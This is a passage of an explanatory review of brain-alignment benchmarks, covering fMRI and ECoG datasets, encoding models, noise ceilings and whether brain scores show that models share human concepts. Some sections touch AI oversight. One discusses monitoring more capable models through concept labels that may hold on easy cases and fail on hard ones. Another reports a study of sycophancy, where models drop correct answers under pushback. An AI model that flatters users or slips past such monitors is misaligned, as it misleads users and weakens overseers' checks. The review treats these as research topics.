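# Brain-alignment benchmarks as evidence that AI models converge on human concepts

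## What is a brain score, and what is it said to show?

Brain-alignment benchmarks compare activity inside an artificial neural network with activity inside a brain when both receive the same input. Researchers use a scanner or electrodes to record people's brain activity while they read sentences, listen to stories or look at photographs. The researchers then give the same material to an AI model and test how well its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, predict the recordings. The brain score is usually the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to material that was not used to fit the prediction.

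A brain score measures brain alignment, which is only a statistical correspondence between a model's activations and brain recordings. The term is slightly unfortunate because "alignment" in AI safety usually refers to whether a system pursues the goals people want it to pursue. Brain alignment doesn't require shared goals, since one person's brain activity predicts another's fairly well whatever the two people intend.

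Some readers of these benchmarks go further and conclude that models with high scores have come to share human concepts. A human concept here is a distinction that people draw and can label consistently, such as "alive" or "tool". If that conclusion holds, and goes on holding as models improve, it would help people supervise models more capable than themselves. They cannot check all of such a model's work, but they can label examples. Someone could mark a few thousand situations as "dangerous" or "harmless", find the pattern in the model's activations that matches those labels, and use it to monitor the model in situations too complicated for a person to judge. This works only if something inside the model corresponds to "dangerous". If capable models draw distinctions that have no human names, the labels will match some other pattern, perhaps one that agrees with the human concept on easy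 cases and departs from it on hard ones.

### Models, brains and concepts

The word "convergence" covers several comparisons, which can give different results. One is between models. Networks that different teams train separately often end up with similar internal representations, and the Platonic representation hypothesis extends this tendency into a general claim about where training leads. This comparison doesn't involve brains, and two models might agree simply because they learned from much the same text. A brain score makes a second comparison, between a model and a brain. A third is between a model and the concepts that people use. It checks whether the model separates living things from non-living things where people do, including in cases that neither has met before, and it requires human judgements but no brain scans.

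*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most direct statements of the convergence claim. The researchers used fMRI recordings of native speakers of English, Chinese and French hearing the same story in their own language. They found that language models trained on different languages had similar internal spaces, especially in their middle layers. They also fitted a regression to predict one language group's brain responses from a model's activations, and found that it predicted the other groups' responses too. They conclude that the brains share a representation of meaning, and that the models converge on it.

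The middle-layer finding compares models with each other, and the listener finding compares models with brains. Neither compares a model with the labels or judgements that people give. The cross-language design is clever because translation changes the sounds, script and grammar, so whatever carries over is unlikely to be any of those. But translations of a story share a lot besides individual concepts, such as who is present, when the scene changes and where the tension rises. "Shared meaning" is a fair name for all of these together, but it is a further claim that the model and listener share the boundaries of any particular concept.

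### The case for a safety benefit

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue at length that brain-like AI would be safer. They point out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that humans cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore fairly safely, and cooperate. These abilities depend on how the brain is built and how it learns, so neuroscience might help engineers reproduce them. They also worry about "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make, such as when an image classifier labels a cow as a camel because the cow is standing on sand. Engineers can fix each such error once they know about it, but there are always more. A system with human-like representations should at least fail in ways that people can anticipate.

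They also propose training models directly on brain data. A brain recording might reveal something about how a person reached a decision, while their choice shows only the result. This could provide a training signal for things people find hard to explain or demonstrate, such as moral judgement or intuitions about a social situation.

This argument differs from the oversight argument above, which needs human labels to work. Mineault and colleagues want brain data most where those labels are hard to get. They also propose to make models more brain-like, rather than infer shared concepts from the scores of existing models. They report that fine-tuning vision models on human similarity judgements made them more robust, and that fine-tuning speech models on fMRI improved their performance on language tasks. But they say nobody had yet clearly demonstrated a use of brain data in fine-tuning that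 was directly relevant to safety, and they cite a null result from an attempt to fine-tune language models on recordings of people making moral decisions (possibly because there was too little data). Because humans wage war and play favourites, they recommend reproducing only selected properties of the brain.

The idea has since become a standard motivation for work in the field. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) says researchers posit that brain-aligned language models "may be safer and more trustworthy", citing Mineault and colleagues. So the hypothesis is being repeated in the literature without new evidence.

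In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether brain alignment is related to sycophancy, the tendency to drop a correct answer when a user pushes back. They studied 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and ranged from 256 million to 10 billion parameters. They scored each model's image-processing part on how well it predicted fMRI responses from eight people in six visual regions, and measured sycophancy with 6,400 two-turn conversations per model. Overall brain alignment had no significant relation to sycophancy (r = −0.255, p = 0.424). Alignment with the early visual cortex, the areas V1 to V3, had a negative correlation with sycophancy of −0.441, with a bootstrap confidence interval from −0.740 to −0.031. This correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out.

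This is thin support. With only 12 models, the ordinary significance test for a correlation of −0.441 gives a p-value of about 0.15. When Shah and colleagues tested six brain regions against five kinds of pressure, one of the 30 combinations reached significance (p = 0.040), and chance alone would produce one or two. Even if the effect is real, it does not show that the model thinks in human categories. Early visual cortex handles edges, contrast and other local features of an image. Shah and colleagues found no such relation in the higher regions that respond selectively to categories such as faces, places or bodies, where one would first look for anything like a shared concept. They interpret the result as evidence that faithful low-level vision helps a model resist misleading statements.

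### What the recordings contain

Most brain scores are based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Active neurons use oxygen, and the scanner detects the change as fresh blood flows in over the next few seconds. It takes a separate measurement for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue containing a great many neurons. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on the standard method of analysis, gives about 100,000 voxels as the size of a typical dataset (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025).

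fMRI is good at showing where something happened and poor at showing when. Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023), in *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, a survey of more than 30 studies, put its resolution in time at three to six seconds. People read several words a second. In one widely used dataset, which Merlin and Toneva also use, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* at a rate of one word every half second, while the scanner took an image every two seconds. Each image therefore covers four new words. Because the blood response rises and fades slowly, the image also carries traces of the words before those. No analysis can cleanly recover what the brain did at a single word from such data. Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, describe the signal as "temporally smeared", and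 they left gaps between their stimuli for that reason.

Two other methods are much faster. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields produced by neurons' electrical activity. It measures the timing of that activity precisely, but its location less precisely. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses grids of electrodes placed directly on the surface of the brain. Because this requires surgery, the participants are the few patients who need the electrodes for medical reasons, and their treatment determines where the electrodes go. Researchers usually analyse the fast, "high-gamma" part of the ECoG signal because it reflects the firing of the neurons underneath each electrode. *The Tracking of Speech Envelope in the Human Cortex* gives this reason for using the range from 75 to 115 cycles per second. ECoG is fast enough to give one measurement per word,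 whereas each fMRI measurement combines the responses to several words.

### Brain-Score and the three language datasets

Brain-Score, with capitals, is a benchmark platform that Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) introduced for vision in *Brain-Score*. They combined several neural and behavioural benchmarks into one number meant to express how similar a network is to the brain's mechanisms for recognising objects, and set up a public website where anyone could submit a model and see its rank. Many later results that people call "brain scores" include no behavioural benchmarks and measure only how well a model predicts neural recordings.

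In 2021 Schrimpf and other co-authors extended the approach to language in *The Neural Architecture of Language*, with 43 models and three existing datasets. The study became the best known in the field, above all for its report that one model accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. The datasets have turned up again and again since. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, who reanalysed all three, give their dimensions:

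| Dataset | Recording | People | Material | Samples | What the regression predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI | 10 | 168 short passages, read one sentence at a time | 627 sentences | 13,553 voxels |
| Fedorenko2016 | ECoG | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences, read one word at a time | 416 words | 97 electrodes |
| Blank2014 | fMRI | 5 | 8 stories, heard | 1,317 scans | 60 brain regions |

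Pereira2018 matters most for what follows. Pereira and colleagues built it for the opposite task, decoding the meaning of what a person was reading from a brain image. In one experiment, participants read 96 passages of four sentences each. These covered 24 broad topics, with four passages per topic. The passages on musical instruments, for example, were about the clarinet, the accordion, the piano and the violin. The other experiment had 72 passages of three or four sentences on 24 different topics. Most of the texts resemble short encyclopaedia entries, though a third of those in the smaller experiment are narratives. Each sentence appeared for four seconds, followed by four seconds of rest, and every participant read every passage three times. The benchmark version includes nine people from the larger experiment and six from the smaller. These are ten different people in all, not quite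 the same group as in the original publication. The benchmark averages the three repetitions into one response per sentence and voxel.

Fedorenko2016 contains only 416 words of text, about a page, and 47 of its 97 electrodes belong to a single participant. Blank2014 has about 44 minutes of scanning per person. Its stories come from a corpus whose writers deliberately included complex and unusual sentence structures, and its recordings are averages over 12 regions in each person's brain instead of individual voxels. None of this makes the data bad, but the three datasets hold recordings from at most 20 people, while Narratives, the largest dataset in Karamolegkou and colleagues' survey, has 345.

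All three sets cover only the language network, a group of mostly left-sided frontal and temporal regions that respond selectively to language. To find it, experimenters compare each person's responses to real sentences and to strings of made-up words. In the fMRI data, they keep the 10% of voxels in certain anatomical areas that show the strongest difference. This makes sense for studying language but is less clearly right for studying concepts, because the scores leave out other regions that may also be relevant. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) mention evidence that the brain represents the wider context of a story outside the language network, in the default network. The cross-language effects that Zada and colleagues found also extended into default-network regions.

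### From activations to a score

GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, is used in much of this research. To score it on the larger Pereira2018 experiment, a researcher gives it each sentence, preceded by the earlier sentences of its passage, because the participants had read those too. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 48 layers of computation. Each layer produces 1,600 numbers for each token. The researcher picks a layer and records its numbers.

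A sentence of 12 tokens has 12 lists of 1,600 numbers but only one brain image, so the researcher has to combine the lists, which is called pooling. One option is to keep only the last token's list, because a model like GPT2-XL reads from left to right and only the last token's list can reflect the whole sentence. Other options are to average the lists or add them up. Adding makes some physical sense because the blood responses to successive words also add up. Hadidi and colleagues found that the last-token method, the most common one, gave the lowest scores on Pereira2018 and particularly disadvantaged models that read in both directions.

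The next step is to correct for the delay in the blood response. In Blank2014, the researcher makes a crude correction by matching each scan with the text from four seconds earlier. Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend a more flexible method, which is to copy the activations at several delays and let the regression weight the copies separately for each voxel. With delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, for example, the regression predicts the response 30 seconds into a recording from what the person saw at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Pereira2018 needs no further correction, because the single response to each sentence comes from a statistical model that already includes the typical shape of the blood response. ECoG is fast enough not to need one.

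The researcher then fits an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from the activations. Let $X$ be a table with one row per sentence and one column per activation, and let $y$ be the list of one voxel's responses to those sentences. The prediction is $Xw$, where $w$ is a list of weights, one for each activation. Ordinary least squares would choose the weights that make the squared error as small as possible. Here that is dangerous, because there are 1,600 weights and at most 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, the regression can typically match the training data exactly, noise included, and then do badly on anything new. The standard remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights:

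$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \; \|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\lambda$ is too low the regression overfits, and if it is too high it underfits, as *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024) explains. Researchers therefore try a range of values and keep the one that works best on a validation portion of the training data. The range can be enormous. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), a study of people watching film clips, used about 78,000 features per stimulus and tried 15 penalties between 1 and 10 billion. (The 2021 language study did without the penalty and used ordinary least squares.)

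The regression fits separate weights for every voxel. The larger Pereira2018 experiment has 12,155 voxels across its participants, so a single layer of GPT2-XL requires more than 19 million fitted weights. The regression can amplify, ignore or combine activations in any proportion, but it cannot apply any non-linear computation of its own. "Linear predictivity" is how well this mapping predicts brain responses to new material.

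The researcher then tests the regression on sentences it was not fitted to. Kauf and colleagues hold out a fifth of the sentences, fit the weights on the rest, predict the responses to the held-out fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been held out once. The score for a voxel is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. Some researchers scatter neighbouring sentences across the training and test sets, while others hold out whole passages, and this choice can change the results a great deal.

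Then there is the noise. If a person reads the same sentence three times, a voxel gives three different responses, because the scanner is imperfect, the head moves, attention drifts and the mind wanders. A model that receives the same sentence makes the same prediction each time, so it can only hope to predict the part that repeats. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) makes the point that even a perfectly accurate model cannot account for all of the variation. The best score that any model could reach is the noise ceiling. Suppose that a recording is the sum of a repeatable signal with variance $S^2$ and independent noise with variance $N^2$, and that the researcher averages $n$ repetitions. A perfect prediction of the signal would then correlate with the recording at

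$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{S^2}{S^2 + N^2/n}}$$

If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is about 0.32 for a single presentation and 0.5 for an average of three. The brain and the model are the same in both cases, and only the amount of scanning differs. Comparing raw correlations from different datasets therefore makes little sense, so researchers divide by the ceiling to get a normalised score.

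A ceiling can also be estimated by comparing people. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) divides a model's correlation by cross-subject prediction accuracy, which is how well other people's brain activity predicts that of the person in question. A response that is reliable but peculiar to one person counts as signal when the ceiling is estimated from repetition, but as noise when it is estimated from other people. Either way, the ceiling is an estimate, and a model can score above 1. Division is also unreliable when the ceiling is close to zero, because a small error in the ceiling then changes the score a lot. Merlin and Toneva, for example, use only voxels with an estimated ceiling above 0.05.

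The last step is to average the scores. Hadidi and colleagues average over each person's voxels and then over people, and they report the layer that scores highest. The published number for GPT2-XL is therefore usually the score of the best of its 48 layers. They followed the 2021 study in choosing the layer by its score on the test data, which is not ideal, but the results hardly changed when they chose it on separate data. Averaging makes models easy to rank but discards a good deal of information. Dupré la Tour and colleagues prefer to plot the accuracy for every voxel on a map of the cortex, which shows where a model predicts well and where it fails.

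They are also careful about what a good prediction shows. If a set of features predicts a voxel's activity, one may conclude only that some of the information in those features is also present in that activity. In one example, they predict brain activity from hand-made labels for the objects and actions in film clips, which are clearly human concepts. The labels predict activity in the higher visual areas that respond to categories, but also in early visual areas and areas that respond to motion. The early visual and motion areas need not represent the labelled categories, because certain kinds of object go together with certain kinds of movement in real films. When the team adds a second set of features that describes motion directly, the labels keep their predictive power only in the category areas.

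### Comparing similarities instead

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, does not use a regression. The researcher computes how similar the model's activations are for every pair of stimuli. The 384 sentences of the larger Pereira2018 experiment make 73,536 pairs. The researcher then does the same with the brain responses and correlates the two lists of similarities. A high correlation means that pairs that are similar in the model also tend to be similar in the brain.

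RSA fits no weights, so it cannot pick out a few useful activations and discard the rest. A model with 50 brain-like dimensions among 1,600 might score very well under ridge regression and poorly under RSA. It is not obvious which score is right, because those 50 dimensions could be enough for reading a labelled concept out of the model but are not enough to support the claim that it organises the world as people do.

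Whether a study finds a positive result can depend on the metric used. Karamolegkou and colleagues counted eight metrics in the studies they surveyed. They describe a reanalysis of the Pereira data in which Minnema and Herbelot tried to decode meanings from brain images and evaluated the results in several ways, including RSA. Only pairwise matching, a lenient test of whether a prediction is closer to the right answer than to one wrong answer, gave a positive result. Karamolegkou and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the evidence for structural similarity between brains and language models remained ambiguous, but they saw some cause for cautious optimism because larger and better models tended to score higher.

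### What "100% of explainable variance" means

In an invented but realistic case, a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.24, and the noise ceiling is 0.32. The normalised score is 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75. Correlations must be squared to give shares of variance. The model explains 0.24², or just under 6%, of the variance in the recordings, and the ceiling corresponds to 0.32², or about 10%. The model therefore explains 56% of the variance that any model could explain, rather than the 75% that the score might suggest.

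All three figures are correct, and each has its use. The 0.75 is the right one for comparing datasets with different amounts of noise. If the experimenters averaged more repetitions and raised the ceiling to 0.5, the same model would get a raw correlation of about 0.375 and the same normalised score. But people can easily mistake that score for a share of variance or, worse, a share of brain activity. The first two figures become equal only when the score reaches 1, because 1 squared is still 1.

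The 2021 study placed GPT2-XL at the top of this scale on one of its datasets. "100% of the explainable variance" means that the model's predictions correlated with the recordings as well as the estimated ceiling allowed. With a ceiling of 0.32, a model could reach 100% and still leave about 90% of the variance in the recordings unexplained. Some of that remainder is scanner noise, and some is real brain activity that did not repeat or that other people did not share.

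The figure also applies only to the voxels, sentences and time resolution of the experiment. Two models with different representations can both reach 100% if the difference does not show up in blood flow over a whole sentence. A distinction that the sentences never involve cannot affect the score. The sentences in Pereira2018 cover topics such as clarinets, birds and natural disasters, so a model could predict the responses of a reader's language network up to the ceiling and still apply the concept "deceptive" differently from any person.

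## What have brain-alignment benchmarks found?

Networks trained on a task, without any brain data, often predict brain activity better than models designed to imitate the brain. This finding is central to the case for convergence, and it first came from studies of vision.

### Monkeys looking at objects

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used electrodes to record from the brains of two macaques, at 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex and 128 in V4. IT is the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and V4 supplies most of its input. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of 64 objects from eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces. The objects appeared at many sizes, positions and angles against unrelated backgrounds, which makes recognition hard for a computer but not for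 a person.

At the time nobody had a good model of IT. Yamins and colleagues generated thousands of small networks and measured how accurately each one sorted the images into categories and how well it predicted the IT recordings. Networks that sorted better also tended to predict better, with a correlation of 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks optimised for sorting. The best of the optimised networks predicted IT as well as networks that the researchers had selected for predicting IT, even though the optimisation used no neural data.

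The team then built a larger, four-layer network, choosing its design using images of entirely different objects from those in the test. The network matched human accuracy on the test images, and its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer below the top best predicted V4, explaining 51.7% of the explainable variance. The order of the layers therefore matched the order of the brain areas, although the team had not designed the network to do this.

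Later work has mostly upheld this ordering. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) again found that early layers predict V4 best and later layers predict IT best. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) found a similar ordering between V1 and V4 for most training tasks, with exceptions such as solving jigsaws and finding edges.

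As a control, Yamins and colleagues (2014) replaced the network's activations with perfect category labels, which encoded the kind of object in each image and nothing else. The labels predicted IT above chance, but significantly worse than the network did. IT evidently responds to a lot besides category, and a network can get much of its score by matching those other responses. A model that mislabels some images can therefore score higher than one that represents only the correct human labels, if it processes images more like the brain does.

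### From vision to language

Schrimpf and co-authors extended this argument to language in their 2021 study. They tested 43 models, ranging from simple word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, to transformers, the architecture behind GPT2-XL and nearly all later language models. Besides the ceiling result for GPT2-XL, they reported that models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, while performance on other language tasks showed no such relation. They also reported high scores for untrained transformers, which have random weights. Training raised scores by about 50% on average, so untrained networks already had about two thirds of the score of trained ones.

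They suggested that prediction also shapes how the brain understands language, because pressure to predict words seemed to make networks more brain-like. They also suggested that the structure of the cortex may itself give children a head start in learning a language, because untrained networks did so well.

The ceiling result has held up worst, because Hadidi and colleagues traced much of the models' success on these datasets to simple features such as a sentence's position in its passage. Others have confirmed that untrained models score above chance, but the reason may be uninteresting. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) used brain recordings of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. They trained their own models on matched texts because the models in the 2021 study differed in size, vocabulary and training data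 all at once.

Among the untrained models that Pasquiou and colleagues tested, the best were an older kind of recurrent network and a table that assigned random numbers to each word. Both had an average correlation of about 0.063, against about 0.047 for an untrained four-layer GPT-2. The random table has almost no architecture. It succeeds because it produces the same numbers whenever a word recurs, and the brain also responds similarly to repetitions of a word. This weakens the idea that untrained transformers score well because they resemble the cortex. Training improved the scores, especially for transformers, but a model's accuracy at predicting text was not a reliable guide to its brain score.

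### "Partially converge"

*Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) is the most systematic of the early language studies. Caucheteux and King used fMRI and MEG recordings of 102 people reading isolated sentences from a set of 400 in Dutch. They trained 36 transformer designs from scratch on the same Dutch Wikipedia text and saved each one at about 100 points during training, so they could track how its brain score changed as it learned.

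They also defined "converge" precisely. A family of models converges on the brain if brain scores rise as the models get better at predicting words, and diverges if the scores fall. If scores are above zero before any training, that part of the similarity is coincidental. Models can converge in this sense and still be very different from the brain.

All three patterns appeared. Untrained networks had a mean fMRI score of 0.019. Scores then rose with word-prediction accuracy, with a correlation of 0.57 in fMRI and 0.77 in MEG, and higher correlations in the middle layers. But the very best word predictors did worse than some weaker ones. Among models that read from left to right, the fMRI score peaked at 0.056 when a model guessed 32% of words correctly, and it was significantly lower for the best models, which guessed 46%. Caucheteux and King suspected that predicting the next word is only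 part of what the brain does, so that a model can become too specialised in it. (Whether scores really stop rising as models improve is a larger question, which later studies have tested with far bigger models.)

The raw scores are small. In one representative model, the middle layer scored 0.048 in fMRI, which corresponds to less than a quarter of one percent of the variance. The score is low partly because it is averaged over the whole brain and each person read each sentence only once. The noise ceiling, estimated from other people's brain responses, was only 0.060. In MEG, the model scored 0.041, above the noise ceiling of 0.020, which shows how rough these ceiling estimates can be.

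Many later studies have also found that middle layers predict brain activity better than other layers, but the evidence that context helps is less consistent. Caucheteux and King found that activations that reflect a word's context predicted brain activity better than a fixed list of numbers for the word. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English, Chinese and French speakers and found no consistent advantage, although context did explain some variance that the fixed lists did not.

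### Before the word begins

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, tested whether the brain predicts upcoming words, as GPT-2 does. If it does, activity just before a word begins should carry information about that word. They recorded from 1,339 ECoG electrodes in nine epilepsy patients listening to a 30-minute podcast, and focused on 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere that responded reliably to individual words.

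Another 50 people guessed each word of the transcript before seeing it. They were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The words that people guessed more accurately tended to be the ones GPT-2 predicted better (r = 0.79), and the most common human guess matched GPT-2's top prediction for 49.1% of words.

In the brain recordings, a regression on fixed word embeddings predicted activity up to 800 milliseconds before a word began. Because neighbouring words are related, the brain's response to "bread" could look like a prediction of "butter" when the two words just often occur together. Goldstein and colleagues still found the effect when they used random numbers for each word instead of embeddings, and when they removed word pairs that occurred more than once. They also found that the upcoming word added to what the previous word already predicted. When GPT-2 had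 guessed a word wrongly, activity before the word matched the wrong guess, and activity afterwards matched the word the patient actually heard.

Researchers still dispute whether the early signal shows prediction or a subtler relation between neighbouring words. Goldstein and colleagues also found that GPT-2's contextual activations predicted 208 left-hemisphere electrodes, including 71 that fixed embeddings did not predict. When they averaged GPT-2's activations over every occurrence of a word, which removes the context, the advantage over fixed embeddings disappeared.

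A follow-up using ECoG, *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025), found that the order of layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 corresponds to the order in which activity unfolds in Broca's area, a frontal language region. Yang and colleagues used fMRI and found little sign of a matching hierarchy across the brain, since every layer predicted activity in much the same regions. These results may be compatible, because the ECoG finding concerns fractions of a second within one region, which fMRI cannot resolve.

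### Specialised models and specialised regions

A brain score averaged across regions hides differences between them. Some regions, for instance, respond more to thinking about other people, while others respond more to places or numbers. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these differences to make a more demanding test of alignment in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*.

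From each of three base language models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers made six "experts", for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They made each expert in two ways, by giving the model a standing instruction to focus on the domain and by fine-tuning it on text from the domain. They first checked that the experts had specialized. Each fine-tuned expert improved most at predicting text from its own domain, for example, and the prompted experts' stories contained more vocabulary from their domains, even when the researchers excluded words that appeared in the instruction.

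Sourati and colleagues located the matching brain regions with Neurosynth, a database that pools published fMRI studies and maps where studies mentioning a term such as "social" report activity. For each region, they ranked the six experts by how much better each predicted activity inside the region than outside it, relative to the other experts. If expertise made no difference, the matching expert's average rank would be 3.5. Their main measure, displacement, is 3.5 minus the actual average rank, so a positive number means the matching experts ranked better than chance on average.

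They ran this on three fMRI datasets: three people who listened to many stories, 49 English speakers who heard *The Little Prince*, and the ten readers of Pereira2018. Pereira2018 has only five networks to match, so the average rank expected by chance is 3. The clearest result came from the prompted LLaMA model and the three story listeners. The matching expert ranked first or second in every region, and the displacement was 1.56. Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of base model, method and dataset, and significant in 12.

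The controls make this convincing. Sourati and colleagues trained six models on the same mixture of all the domains, so they differed only by chance. They trained others on pirate English and similar changes of style, and prompted some to be experts in subjects such as the anatomy of zebra stripes. The style-trained models differed from one another nearly four times as much as the real experts did, but the differences did not fall in the predicted regions. Giving a model a domain's vocabulary without any instruction produced weaker alignment in seven of nine comparisons. Both exceptions involved Qwen, whose prompted experts also behaved the least distinctly.

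The effects are tiny, however. Inside its own region, the matching expert's correlation with the recordings exceeded the other experts' by between 0.00015 and 0.0065. Searching for good settings, such as which layer to use, also inflates the results. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the experts and ran the same search, they still got an average displacement of 0.31, compared with 0.55 for the correct labels. The difference is highly significant (p = 0.0002) but smaller than the headline figures. The results also depended on how the researchers made the experts, in ways that nobody predicted. The spatial expert matched its region when made by prompting but was at chance when made by fine-tuning, while the numerical expert did better with fine-tuning.

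Even so, this may be the best evidence from brain recordings that language models make some of the same broad distinctions as people. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the distinction between social and spatial content that the instruction brings out must already be in the model. But these are whole subject areas, much broader than concepts such as "promise" or "threat".

The result also shows that models with nearly identical whole-brain accuracy, the usual score, can emphasise quite different things. Turning LLaMA into experts changed its whole-brain accuracy on the 49-person dataset by just 0.1% with prompting and 1.0% with fine-tuning, and neither change was significant.

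### Whose brain does the model resemble?

Most research on brain alignment uses English, so it is unclear whether "brain-like" models also resemble the brains of people who speak other languages. Some evidence suggests that they do. Zada and colleagues found transfer between three languages, and *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain* (2025) reports transfer to languages that were not used to fit the regression, even those from other language families.

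Zada and colleagues found modest agreement between models that were each trained on a single language. They rotated one model's internal space to line up with another's and compared the two on new sentences. Relative to untrained models, the correlation was 0.054 in the first layer and rose to 0.154 in the later middle layers.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, reused the same *Little Prince* recordings to study a different question. They used data from 112 people, of whom 49 had heard the story in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. They scored seven models on each group, giving the models the text in the listeners' language. The key comparison is between LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, and Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture and size but was trained on text that was about 55% Chinese. The table gives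 normalised scores.

| Model | Main training language | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | English | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| mBERT | Multilingual | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| XLM-R Large | Multilingual | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| BLOOM-7B | Multilingual | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
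| Qwen2.5-7B | Multilingual | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

LLaMA-2 predicts brain activity in English listeners much better than in Chinese listeners, and Baichuan2 does the reverse. The multilingual models do about equally well with English, Chinese and French listeners. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that Baichuan2 does worst with English, but by their figures it does worst with French.

Scanner differences can't explain why LLaMA-2 better predicts the English listeners and Baichuan2 the Chinese ones. A different institution collected the data for each language, so one group could be easier to predict than the other, but that would affect both models alike. Differences in the quality of the two models' training data are harder to rule out, since nobody trained this pair as a controlled experiment.

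Guo and colleagues also report that alignment falls as the listener's language becomes grammatically more distant from the model's main language, beyond the effect of training data. The evidence is very limited, as they acknowledge, because it comes from only three languages. The drop was 2.3 times as steep in a frontal region associated with syntax as in a temporal region associated with word meaning. If this difference also appears with more languages, it favours the convergence view, because it suggests that meaning carries over between languages better than grammar does.

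The reversal weakens the benchmark's support for the claim that models are becoming "human-like". LLaMA-2 scores 0.85 when predicting the brain activity of English speakers listening to English, but 0.50 for Chinese speakers. The benchmark therefore partly measures how well the language of a model's training text matches the language of the people in the scanner.

The ordinary explanation is that LLaMA-2 processes Chinese poorly, so its activations for the Chinese text contain less of the story. This fits Guo and colleagues' transfer test, in which regressions fitted to English kept 73% of the within-language performance for French and 52% for Chinese. The benchmark cannot separate how well a model processes a language from which concepts it has, so the result does not show that LLaMA-2 has "English concepts".

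Researchers also disagree about how much the training material matters. Qu, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Brain Score Tracks Shared Properties of Languages*, trained models on languages from many different families and found very similar brain scores. Models trained on the human genome, Python code or only nested parentheses also did reasonably well, and in some cases came close to the models trained on natural language. Yet *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that models trained on protein sequences scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest model trained on text scored 0.23, even though the architecture and training task were largely the same.

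The protein result is good evidence against the view that any large network will predict brain activity. But genomes and parentheses have nothing to do with clarinets or natural disasters, so if models trained on them can approach a language model's score, the score cannot depend much on shared concepts. It is hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from the training material and how much from each team's scoring method until someone runs both sets of models on the same benchmark.

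### What the researchers claim

Some papers make bold claims about convergence. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023), Caucheteux, Gramfort and King write that earlier results suggest that training language models to predict words "suffices to make them converge to brain-like computations", although they also list many things that language models of the time did badly. *Brain-AI convergence*, a 2026 perspective article, goes further and calls it likely that brains and AI independently arrived at the same strategy of learning by prediction.

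The researchers who ran the experiments usually claim less than convergence on human concepts. Caucheteux and King qualify their conclusion because the best models' scores fell. Goldstein and colleagues argue that brains and language models share three principles (predicting the next word, calculating how unexpected it was once it arrives, and representing words in context) but say the internal mechanisms differ. Guo and colleagues claim only that model activations predict brain activity, which they distinguish from models using the brain's algorithms. Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment is more robust than people had thought, and less informative about shared computation. Qu and colleagues doubt that a high score alone can establish human-like processing.

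Zada and colleagues are unusual in stating their conclusion in terms of concepts. Yamins and colleagues compared their network's accuracy with people's on eight kinds of object, but none of the language studies tested whether a model and a person would apply the same concept to the same cases.

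## What can a good linear prediction show in principle?

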